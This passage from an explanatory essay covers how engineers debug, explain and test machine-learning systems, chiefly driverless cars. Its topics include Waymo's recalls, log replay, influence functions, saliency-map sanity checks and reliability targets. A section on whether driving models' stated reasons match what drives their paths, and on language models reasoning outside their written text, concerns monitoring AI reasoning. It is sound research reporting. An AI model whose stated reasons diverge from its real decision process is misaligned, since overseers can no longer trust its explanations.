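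On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A query is not a finding that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

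Outsiders can't check much of this, since NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Citations are also an uneven measure because, as Koopman points out, Austin's buses have cameras that record violations automatically, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record around school buses may be ten times worse than that of human drivers, while the company considers it better.

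An Austin school police officer compared Waymo with human drivers, saying that about 98% of those who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because a fleet meets far more buses than one driver does. But a person who gets a fine can decide to wait next time, while a fleet keeps the same fault until engineers find and repair it.

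### Driving in fewer places until the repair is ready

Before a company can repair a fault, it can prevent some repeats of the failure by narrowing the operating domain. Waymo did this within hours on 20 April 2026, after an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The software detected the water, and the car slowed down but did not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles. Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. These changes did not make the software stop for deep water, and in May Waymo was still working on the final remedy.

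The method works less well if nobody knows in advance where the hazard will be. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first fault would need a repair to path planning, and the second a repair to perception.

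Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists that restriction as the interim remedy. From 16 June, Waymo installed software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

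The symptom recurred between 1 October and 6 November, when eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and that three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving across the country. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the new recall at 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still developing a remedy in late November, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

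The autumn incidents may have had the same cause as those in May or a new one. Either way, the June software had not removed the symptom, and the company went back to keeping its cars off freeways, the only measure that reliably did.

### Replaying a log with one thing changed

Engineers usually start looking for a cause in the robot's log, which records what its sensors received and what its software did. They rerun the software on the recorded sensor data to check that it makes the same mistake. It may not, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding slightly, which can move a score near a cut-off to the other side. Once they can repeat the failure, they change one thing and replay the log.

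In the school bus case there were two components to change. If engineers replayed one of the September logs with each combination of old and new parts, Waymo's description of the fault implies these results:

| Prediction method | Priority feature on | Priority feature off |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 August | Car waits | Car waits |
| From 20 August | Car drives on | Car waits |

Of the four combinations, only the new prediction method with the feature on fails. Testing either one without the other would have revealed no fault. With 20 components that can each be old or new, there are more than a million combinations, so engineers need some idea of where to look.

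If a release contains 1,000 separate changes and one of them causes a failure, an engineer can install half of them, replay the log to see whether the failure remains, and keep halving the group that contains the fault. This takes about ten replays, since 2^10 is 1,024. But a retrained network counts as a single change. If the search leads to the network, the engineer can't divide it further, because a mixture of old and new weights would be a network that nobody trained.

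Replay also works better on a modular pipeline than on an end-to-end model, because an engineer can correct the list of objects by hand and see whether the planner then plans correctly. NHTSA asked Waymo for such intermediate records in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). For each school bus incident, it requested video alongside the car's planned paths and its predictions of where other road users would go. If the video did not fully explain the car's behaviour, Waymo was to add views of whatever had influenced the decision.

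Engineers can still test an end-to-end model by changing its input. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected a score, can suggest what to change. Engineers might remove a shadow from an image and find that the pedestrian's score rises from 0.43 to 0.58. This shows that the shadow mattered in that image, but it doesn't establish that shadows are the network's general problem or explain what in the training made the network sensitive to them.

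A replay also becomes unreliable once the replayed car behaves differently from the real one. If the real car drove past the bus and the replayed car waits, the next recorded image comes from a place the replayed car never reached. Other drivers also keep following their recorded paths, even if they would have reacted to the change. Engineers then need a simulator that can generate new images and let other road users respond. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that how closely a planner matches a recorded human path is a poor guide to how well it drives in a simulation where its actions take effect. A repair that brings the car's output closer to the log may therefore not make it drive better.

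### Finding groups of errors

A single log can't show whether a failure is a one-off or part of a pattern, so engineers sort many test cases into groups and compare the error rates. SMIRK's testers used this method to find their detector's weakness at the edge of the picture. They could do this because the simulator had recorded every pedestrian's position.

A fault is often hard to find because nobody has recorded the property it depends on. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examines a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat it. The researchers measured how often the network scored a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The figure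 was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without, who still needed a diagnosis. The gap was not visible in the overall figure of 0.87, and the researchers found it only because a radiologist labelled the drains in the images.

Software can look for such groups without labels. A network turns each image into a long list of numbers on the way to its answer, and similar images tend to get similar lists. A program can group images with similar lists and flag any group with many errors. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built *Domino*, a tool of this kind that also suggests a description of each group in words. They tested it on 1,235 cases in which they knew which group the network handled badly. *Domino* found the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, so a developer who relied on it would still miss most such weaknesses. It produced the group's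 exact name in 35% of cases.

Searching through many groups also produces false leads. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of images of every kind. If engineers check 1,000 groups of 100 images each, about four groups will have an error rate of 12% or more by chance. The engineers should test any suspicious group on fresh images before spending weeks on a repair. Even when a group's high error rate is real, as with the distant children that SMIRK's detector missed, it shows where the errors are but not what causes them.

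### Tracing an error to training examples

If the fault comes from the data, engineers want to know which examples are responsible. The direct way to find out is to remove one example at a time, retrain and see whether the error goes away. For SMIRK, that would mean training the network thousands of times. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted influence functions to modern machine learning. These functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining the network.

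The method uses the same slopes as training does. For the failed case *x*, a program calculates how fast the loss would rise with each weight, which gives a list of slopes *g*ₓ. It does the same for a training example *z*. If the network learned from *n* examples, then removing *z* changes the loss on *x* by approximately

(1/*n*) × *g*ₓ · *H*⁻¹*g*_z

The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. *H* is a table of curvatures, which describe how the slopes change as the weights change, and *H*⁻¹ is its inverse.

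Ignoring *H* for the moment, suppose a network has two weights and the failed case has slopes of 2 and −1. Training example A has slopes of 1 and −1, so the sum is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3. Because the sum is positive, removing A would increase the error. Example B has slopes of −2 and 1, which gives −5, so removing B would reduce the error. An engineer would look at B first, perhaps to check its label.

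Koh and Liang tried this on a fault they had planted. They trained a simple model, not a deep network, on the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They removed most of the children who had not returned, so that three of the four remaining children had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many other children. Its weights did not reveal the reason, since 14 of its 127 inputs had a larger weight than the input for being a child. The researchers then calculated how much each training record influenced the prediction for one wrongly classified child. The four children in the training data each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential record.

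Influence is harder to estimate in deep networks. For SMIRK's 7.5 million weights, *H* would have 56 trillion entries, so programs have to approximate it. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) reported in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the quality of the estimates depends on the network's depth and width and on details of its training. Even an exact calculation for one network may not hold for another trained with a different random seed, if changing the seed alters an output more than removing an example does.

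Robots bring a further difficulty, because a failed task has no single wrong answer to take the slopes of. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *CUPID*, a method for robots that learn from human demonstrations. It works in four steps:

1. Run the trained robot many times and record which attempts succeed.
2. For every action in those attempts, estimate how each demonstration made that action more or less likely.
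3. Add up the effects, counting a demonstration in favour if it encouraged the actions in successful attempts and against if it encouraged those in failures.
4. Drop the demonstrations with the worst totals and retrain.

On RoboMimic, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, the researchers matched the best results for that type of robot policy with less than a third of the demonstrations. They saw similar gains on real arms, and the method could also pick out demonstrations that had taught the robot a misleading cue. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) needs fewer robot runs because it scores demonstrations by how well the retrained network predicts the actions in a small set of good examples. Its developers tested it on more than 60 tasks, in simulation and on real robots.

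All these methods rank data that engineers already have. If a detector fails on electric scooters because its training set has none, no training example is the cause. The highest-ranked images may show cyclists, which is a useful hint, but the engineers still have to work out that scooters are missing.

### Retraining and testing for regressions

Once engineers know which kind of case a network handles badly, they collect more examples of it. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, described this routine in a 2021 conference talk. Tesla's engineers wrote 221 triggers, small programs that made customers' cars send back video when, for example, the camera and radar readings didn't match. The company trained a network on the clips, ran it in customers' cars without letting it steer, collected the cases where it seemed wrong and trained again, repeating this loop seven times.

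New data can bring large but uneven gains. Fei and colleagues found that retraining improved a robot arm's performance far more when cameras were moved than when the arm started in new poses. Training can also make other behaviour worse. Pretraining raised Qwen-RobotManip's overall score but slightly lowered its score with reworded instructions, which a developer who looked only at the overall score would have missed.

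Engineers look for such losses with regression tests, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one must handle too. In ordinary software, one test per repaired bug is often enough. A trained network needs many, because a similar case can fail while the original passes. If an update raises the failure rate for children from 1% to 2%, a test with 100 images of children will have about one failure before the update and two after, a difference that could easily be luck. With 10,000 images, there will be about 100 failures before and 200 after, which clearly shows a regression.

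The tests must also stay out of the training data. If engineers train on the log of a failure and then replay the same log, the new network may pass because it has memorised that scene. They need to test it on similar scenes that were not in its training data, such as other buses with different light patterns. Waymo validated its November fix before releasing it but has not published the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether they included cases where the car's software had low confidence in its reading of a bus's signals.

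Some researchers change a few weights directly instead of retraining. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, start from a list of inputs and the correct answer for each. Changing a weight in an ordinary network can switch later neurons on or off, which makes the effect hard to calculate. Their method therefore uses two copies of the network, one that keeps the old weights and determines which neurons are on, and another that calculates the output with new weights in a single layer. The output then changes linearly with the new weights, so a standard solver can find the smallest change that corrects every listed input, or prove that no change to that layer can correct them all.

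The proof covers the inputs on the list and can be extended to some infinite sets, such as every blend of a clear image and a foggy version of it. Accuracy on other inputs can still fall, by an amount that depends on which layer the repair changes. A repaired network therefore needs the same regression tests as a retrained one.

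## Can a network's decisions be explained?

People need explanations for different purposes. An engineer whose car failed to brake wants a cause that also predicts other failures, so that one repair works in many scenes. A crash investigator wants to know what happened in one crash and needs records made at the time. A clinician has a few minutes to decide whether to trust an output about one patient. A regulator has to judge a whole fleet, and an explanation of one decision is only one sample of the fleet's behavior. "The software did not detect the pedestrian" might satisfy the investigator, but the engineer would still need to find out why the software missed the pedestrian and where else it would fail.

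All four need the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful, and much of the research since 2018 has been about how to tell whether an explanation is faithful.

### Heat maps from slopes

The usual explanation for an image network's decision is a heat map. The simplest kind colours the pixels with the largest slopes, where a pixel's slope is how fast the network's score rises as that pixel gets brighter. Someone designing a patch to fool the network would use the same slopes.

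A slope can miss something important. Suppose that a pixel on a pedestrian's jacket adds one point to the score for each step of brightness up to 50, and nothing after that. At a brightness of 200 the slope is zero, so the map leaves the pixel dark even though it added 50 points. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a blank image and averaging the slopes on the way to the real one:

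contribution = (pixel − blank value) × average slope along the way

For the jacket, that gives 200 × 0.25 = 50. Another method, Grad-CAM, uses slopes at a late layer of the network and produces a coarser map. Guided backpropagation discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, producing maps with crisp outlines that people tend to like.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a map can help with debugging only if it depends on the network's weights. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps each time. The plain slope maps and the Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even after every layer had been randomised. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several groups of layers had been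 randomised, although the signs of the values no longer matched the original.

The team also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize which label went with each picture. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced images strikingly similar to some of the maps. The outline of a bird in a heat map may therefore show only that the photograph contains a bird.

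Part of this result depended on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed the test. The case against guided backpropagation is therefore weaker than it looked in 2018, but the warning about judging maps by eye still holds.

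Developers of newer methods now run the randomisation test themselves. The maps in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) change progressively as more layers are randomised. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) proposed further tests and checked them on a network with a planted shortcut, where a smoothed variant of integrated gradients scored better than the original. These improvements concern whether a map reflects the network, but a map that does can still be useless to the person reading it.

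### Planted faults that people missed

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds. When given skies and forests with no animals, it chose the matching label 97% of the time. The heat maps correctly emphasised the background.

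The team then asked 54 people to imagine they were quality testers at a company that sells such networks, and to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each one for sale. Across three kinds of heat map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most testers noticed that the second network's map did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. They were much firmer in rejecting a network trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see its wrong answers. The maps would not have helped much there, since a mislabelled training image had nearly the same map as it did with the correct label.

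These testers at least saw images that contained the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied engineers who don't know what to look for. They planted three shortcuts in different networks: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In a study with 200 people, they told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. They tested heat maps, rankings of influential training examples, and scores for how much an output depends on a concept the user names.

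None of the three was effective for the uninformed group. In the informed group, the team found evidence that only the concept scores helped, and only with shortcuts a person could see. Heat maps also sometimes pointed to a shortcut that the network did not use. So an engineer who already suspects that a network relies on the hospital tag may be able to confirm it, but the suspicion has to come from somewhere else. Similarly, it took a radiologist to label the chest drains in the X-rays of collapsed lungs.

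### Explanations with a guarantee

A few researchers attach a mathematical proof to the explanation. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, start from the fact that some mistakes are worse than others. Reading a stop sign as "no passing" is bad, but reading it as a 60 km/h limit could be catastrophic. Their method, ViTaX, lets the user name the dangerous alternative. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect a switch to that alternative, then looks for the longest stretch from the top of the ranking for which a proof program can show that

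lowest possible "stop" score > highest possible "60" score

when each of those pixels changes by up to a chosen amount. Halving the search each time keeps the work manageable, so a picture with 1,024 values needs about ten proofs. The user gets a statement of the form "even if these pixels change this much, the network will still prefer 'stop' to '60'".

Heat maps do not offer that kind of certainty, but the guarantee covers only one image and assumes that all the other pixels stay the same. Rain or a new shadow would change them. The tests used handwritten characters, traffic signs and a network for taxiing aircraft, all much smaller problems than interpreting a driverless car's view of a junction.

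### Using a simple model instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and instead use models designed to be interpretable. She reasoned that if an explanation agreed with the network on every input, the network would be unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the user cannot tell which.

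Rudin also denied that simple models have to be less accurate. For example, some American courts use a secret commercial formula called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, but three short rules about age, sex and previous offences did about as well.

That example works because each input means something by itself, unlike a single pixel. Nobody has found a short list of rules about pixels that recognises pedestrians as well as a trained network does. Rudin's group has a partial solution, a network that compares parts of an image with parts of stored examples, so the user can see which bird's head was matched with which. The user can follow that last step, but a deep network still determines what counts as similar. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a network designed to make the role of each image patch easier to read. The network's heat maps passed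 the randomisation test, but a person still has to work out what about the patch mattered.

For robots, Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions made after perception. Once software has a list of objects with distances and speeds, anyone can check a rule such as SMIRK's four-second limit. An end-to-end model doesn't separate perception from decisions, and its developers have been looking for other ways to make its decisions at least partly checkable.

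### Readable outputs in end-to-end driving

One way to explain a network's decisions is to have it output more than a path. Waymo's model also outputs objects and road elements. In October 2025, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy described similar outputs, including a 3D reconstruction of the scene and reasoning in ordinary language. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 generates a short reason before each path, such as "nudge left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side."

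NVIDIA's developers had to write new training data to teach a driving model to explain its decisions, because they found the existing explanations poor. Some were only advice to be cautious, and others were based on irrelevant details such as sunny weather. Some even included events that had not happened yet, because the labellers had watched the whole clip. Each new label links one driving decision to a cause that was visible beforehand. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, the resulting model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that output only a path, and left the road 35% less often in simulation.

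Those results suggest that training on reasons improves driving, but they don't establish that the sentence on the screen caused the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, notes that some designs compute the text and the path separately from the same internal features, partly because long reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. In those designs, replacing the text with nonsense wouldn't change the path. Similarly, if a network's list of objects includes a pedestrian and its path runs through the pedestrian, an engineer can't conclude that perception worked and planning failed unless the path depends on the list.

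### Do the stated reasons match the causes?

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at its action. In its strict test of faithful reasoning, someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right" in the model's text, and the model should then plan a right turn even though the images have not changed.

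In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on four driving models. They edited each model's text, fed it back with the original images and measured how far the planned path moved. Because any rewording can move the path slightly, they subtracted the shift caused by a harmless paraphrase. They also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the shift from editing the text, after the subtraction, as a percentage of the shift from blanking the cameras.

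| Edit to the text | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 26 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace it with dots | 17 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 4 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Rewrite the decision, e.g. left for right | 10 | −1 | 15 | 19 |
| Negate the decision with a template | 1 | 4 | 3 | 18 |

(ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes.)

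The presence of text affects AutoVLA and ORION more than its content does. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responds consistently to the text's meaning, and even there the largest effect is about a fifth as large as the effect of blanking the cameras.

Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so the percentages may make the effects look smaller than they are. For Alpamayo-1.5, the rewritten decision moved the end of the path by an average of 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which could put a car partly in the next lane. A larger effect may not be better, because the edited sentences are often false, and a car that followed a false sentence over its own cameras would be dangerous. A weak response may be good for safety, but it means the sentence is only a small part of the reason for the path.

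The team also compared unedited text with the accompanying path. When AutoVLA's text gave a direction, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases in one set of scenes and 66 of 74 in another. The path matched the text in 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, no better than chance. Some of these mismatches could come from the measure, which is based only on where the path ends. On a road that bends right, a car can nudge left and still end up to the right of where it started.

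People expect a stated reason both to predict what the car will do and to influence it, and these results show that the two are separate. AutoVLA's text predicts well which way the car will go, but changing its content hardly affects the path. Alpamayo-1.5's text influences the path more but predicted its direction poorly.

NVIDIA reported that reinforcement learning made Alpamayo-R1's reasons and actions 37% more consistent. According to Manalu and colleagues, the version of R1 they tested had not been trained this way, but Alpamayo-1.5 had. That may be why 1.5 responds to all three changes of meaning and R1 mainly to one. However, reinforcement learning did not help 1.5 with direction.

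In a last experiment, the team edited the camera images to remove the object that a model's text had cited as the reason for its decision. The new text no longer cited the missing object, which means the stated reasons depend on what the cameras show. But the new path did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left, but the path stayed about the same.

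Better reasoning and better driving don't reliably go together across models either. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if they changed. A green light might be the reason the car is moving, for instance, while a parked van is merely visible. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, where guessing would give 45.8%. The correlation between these scores and the error in the planned paths was −0.1. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but a buyer clearly could not use the quality of a model's answers to judge its driving. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, far below the 70.6% of the general-purpose model with which Chembu and colleagues paired it, so training for driving may have damaged its ability to answer such questions. (Answers in the wrong format counted as errors, which could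 account for part of the drop.)

Developers can train for faithfulness directly. Foutter and colleagues first had a person compare 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo models with and without reinforcement learning, and found that the paths often improved even where the reasoning had not. They then trained a second network, Pinocchio, to check each link in a chain:

scene → description → justification → manoeuvre → path

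They rewarded their driving model when the links were consistent. Its faithfulness, as they measured it, was 4% higher than with the best existing training method and 18% higher than with training on path error alone. It also responded 1.6 times as well as an existing model when they edited rare hazards into or out of a scene. They prove that a faithful model must pass these checks, but a model could pass every one and still compute its path some other way.

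Making the path depend only on the stated manoeuvre could close that loophole, but the words "turn right" don't give the position of the kerb. The planner therefore needs the images too, and with them it can produce a path that doesn't depend on the words.

### Reading and steering internal features

Engineers can also look for causes in the network's internal activity instead of the text it produces. Most of the methods come from research on language models, where opinion has recently moved away from the long-held view that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts. The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neurons in one large language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata also retrained an old image classifier with ordinary design improvements and could then interpret nearly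 every neuron in its last layer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) found that a language model's neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases.

Even if we could understand each neuron in a network, its decisions might still be hard to explain, because many neurons act at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a short pseudonymous study, reports that the largest language model in one family needs about twenty times as many neurons for each word or word fragment as the smallest.

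Some leading teams no longer have a complete explanation as their main goal. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Lindsey's reasons, which recalls the driving experiments, is that newer language models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their text is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems.

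Lindsey's update is about language models, and Cammarata's essay covers language models and image classifiers, so neither is evidence about robots. But many vision-language-action models contain a language model, and researchers have begun to apply the same tools to these models. The simplest tool is a probe, a weighted sum of neuron activity that researchers fit to a known quantity, such as the gripper's height. If the probe predicts the height well, the information is present in the network, although the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers steer the network by changing the activity while the robot runs and checking whether the robot's movement changes.

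In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) studied OpenVLA in simulation and π0 on a real UR5 arm. They found internal directions associated with ideas such as speed and height, and changed the robot's behaviour by acting on them, without retraining. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) starts from features that researchers choose in advance, so that they can compare each reading with a known true value.

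Methods developed for language models don't always work well on robot models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that, in a study of five robot models, summarizing internal activity by averaging it across the whole input destroyed information the robot needs to act. The paper also traces where an instruction takes effect in π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, partly by copying internal activity from one run into another. If a robot arm reaches for the soup when told to fetch the tomato sauce, an engineer could use that method to find out whether the word "tomato" reached the part of the network that produces the movement.

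## How rarely may a safety-critical machine fail, and how did that limit early machine learning?

If engineers can't fully predict or explain a trained network's mistakes, they have to ask how many mistakes its users can tolerate. O'Reilly's *Machine learning requires a fundamentally different deployment approach* (2019) argues that a learned program will always make some errors, so the only question is whether the error rate is acceptable. The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm one error does and whether anyone can correct it in time.

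### Where errors were cheap

A bad film recommendation does little harm, because the viewer can pick another film. A misread cheque costs more, but a cheque-reading machine can leave a cheque for a clerk to read. In 1996, banks began using a neural network system from AT&T's laboratories to read cheques. In a test on business cheques, it read 82% correctly, passed 17% to a person and misread 1%. The system would have paid for itself by reading only half the cheques, as long as it misread no more than 1%.

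Spam filters also treated some errors as worse than others. In 1998, researchers at Stanford and Microsoft described a learned filter that discarded a message only if it rated the message at least 99.9% likely to be junk, because losing a real email is worse than deleting an advertisement by hand. By 2010, Microsoft was using a learned model to predict which advertisements people would click in its search engine, Bing. A wrong prediction meant someone saw a less interesting advertisement. Developers could check each prediction against whether the person clicked, so they could measure the model's errors and retrain it without hurting anyone.

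Researchers tried neural networks in cars and clinics just as early, but kept people in charge. From the late 1980s, a small network called ALVINN steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University with a person on board who could take over. In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration approved PAPNET, which used neural networks to recheck cervical smears that laboratory staff had already judged normal. It picked out suspicious cells, which a person then examined to make the diagnosis.

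Cars still followed this pattern two decades later, with a driver in the clerk's role who had only seconds to act. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015, and developers then almost always had a trained operator behind the wheel. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) found that the safety arguments for the driving features then on sale all relied on a human driver who could take over.

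### The limits in numbers

For large passenger aircraft, the usual limit is about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It applies to each failure condition separately, such as the loss of all flight controls. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If about 100 different failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, each may contribute a hundredth of the total:

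1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, checked whether this limit is unreasonably strict. They calculated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, which implies that each aircraft flies some 3,300 hours a year. They thought the limit was reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems. The limit was stricter for one safety processor for urban trains, which had to fail less than once in a trillion hours. A surgical robot could be far less reliable and still reduce the risk to patients, because human surgeons make mistakes fairly often.

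Nobody set such a limit for human drivers, so developers of driverless cars usually compare them with the actual rate of road deaths. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, used US figures for 2013, when road crashes killed 32,719 people in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. There were also 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

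At an average of 25 mph, the road figure equals one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, which is close to the target of one accident per 10 million hours for a whole aircraft. However, an airliner crash can kill hundreds of people, and the aircraft target covers only failures of the aircraft's own systems, while the road figure includes deaths from all causes, such as drunk driving and worn tyres.

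### Average accuracy and rare disasters

Alyssa Vance, who had worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs, argued in 2022 that self-driving cars had fallen behind language models and image generators because of limits like these. Most machine learning benchmarks measure average performance, but a driverless car has to make fatal mistakes as rarely as human drivers do.

Vance put numbers on the gap. The best networks read about 99.9% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set. Redwood Research, a laboratory that was studying how to prevent rare failures, had reached about 99.997% with a text generator. For human drivers, Vance started from one death per 100 million miles and assumed 100 decisions per mile:

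1/100,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000,000

One fatal error in ten billion decisions is a success rate of 99.99999999%. Vance's post has one nine too many, which would mean one error in 100 billion. By these figures, the text generator failed about 300,000 times as often as a human driver.

The number of nines required depends on what counts as a decision. A program that updates its plan ten times a second at 25 mph makes 1,440 decisions per mile, and would have to make fewer than one fatal error per 144 billion decisions to match the same drivers. The death rate per mile doesn't depend on how decisions are counted, so it is the better figure to use.

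A larger problem is that Vance's comparison counts every error by the network but only fatal errors by the driver. The 2013 figures include about 174 reported crashes for every death, and drivers make many more mistakes that don't cause a crash. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image can also still detect them in the next, a fraction of a second later. If its misses were independent, a detector with an error rate of one in a thousand would miss three times in a row only once in a billion. Misses often aren't independent, because a child in dark clothes is hard to see in all three images. Even so, a car can be as safe as a human driver without a network that is right 99.99999999% of the time.

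"Worst-case" is also a slightly misleading name for the human standard, because the death rate is an average over good and bad drivers. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes.

Vance's comparison therefore exaggerates the gap, but the main point holds. A benchmark score of 99.9% is almost no evidence about events that happen once in 100 million miles. Vance expected each extra nine of reliability to take about as much engineering work as the last, which implies slow progress rather than a permanent barrier. Waymo's cars have since driven more than 200 million miles without a driver.

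The same reasoning applies to some machines that can't injure anyone. Vance estimated that to match the human staff, a language model serving McDonald's customers could have a racist outburst in no more than one of 2.5 billion conversations. In the drive-through system Vance worked on, the language model did not write any replies, and people approved every line in advance.

### Three divided by the failure rate

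Even if a machine met such a limit, its developers would struggle to show it by testing. Suppose that the machine fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it passes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* need enough trials that a machine with a failure rate of *p* would pass them all only 5% of the time:

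(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. A perfect score on MNIST's 10,000 test images would therefore show only that the error rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. The table applies the rule to several other limits.

| Failure | Limit | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Misread cheque | 1 in 100 | 300 cheques |
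| Reported road crash | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Reported road injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
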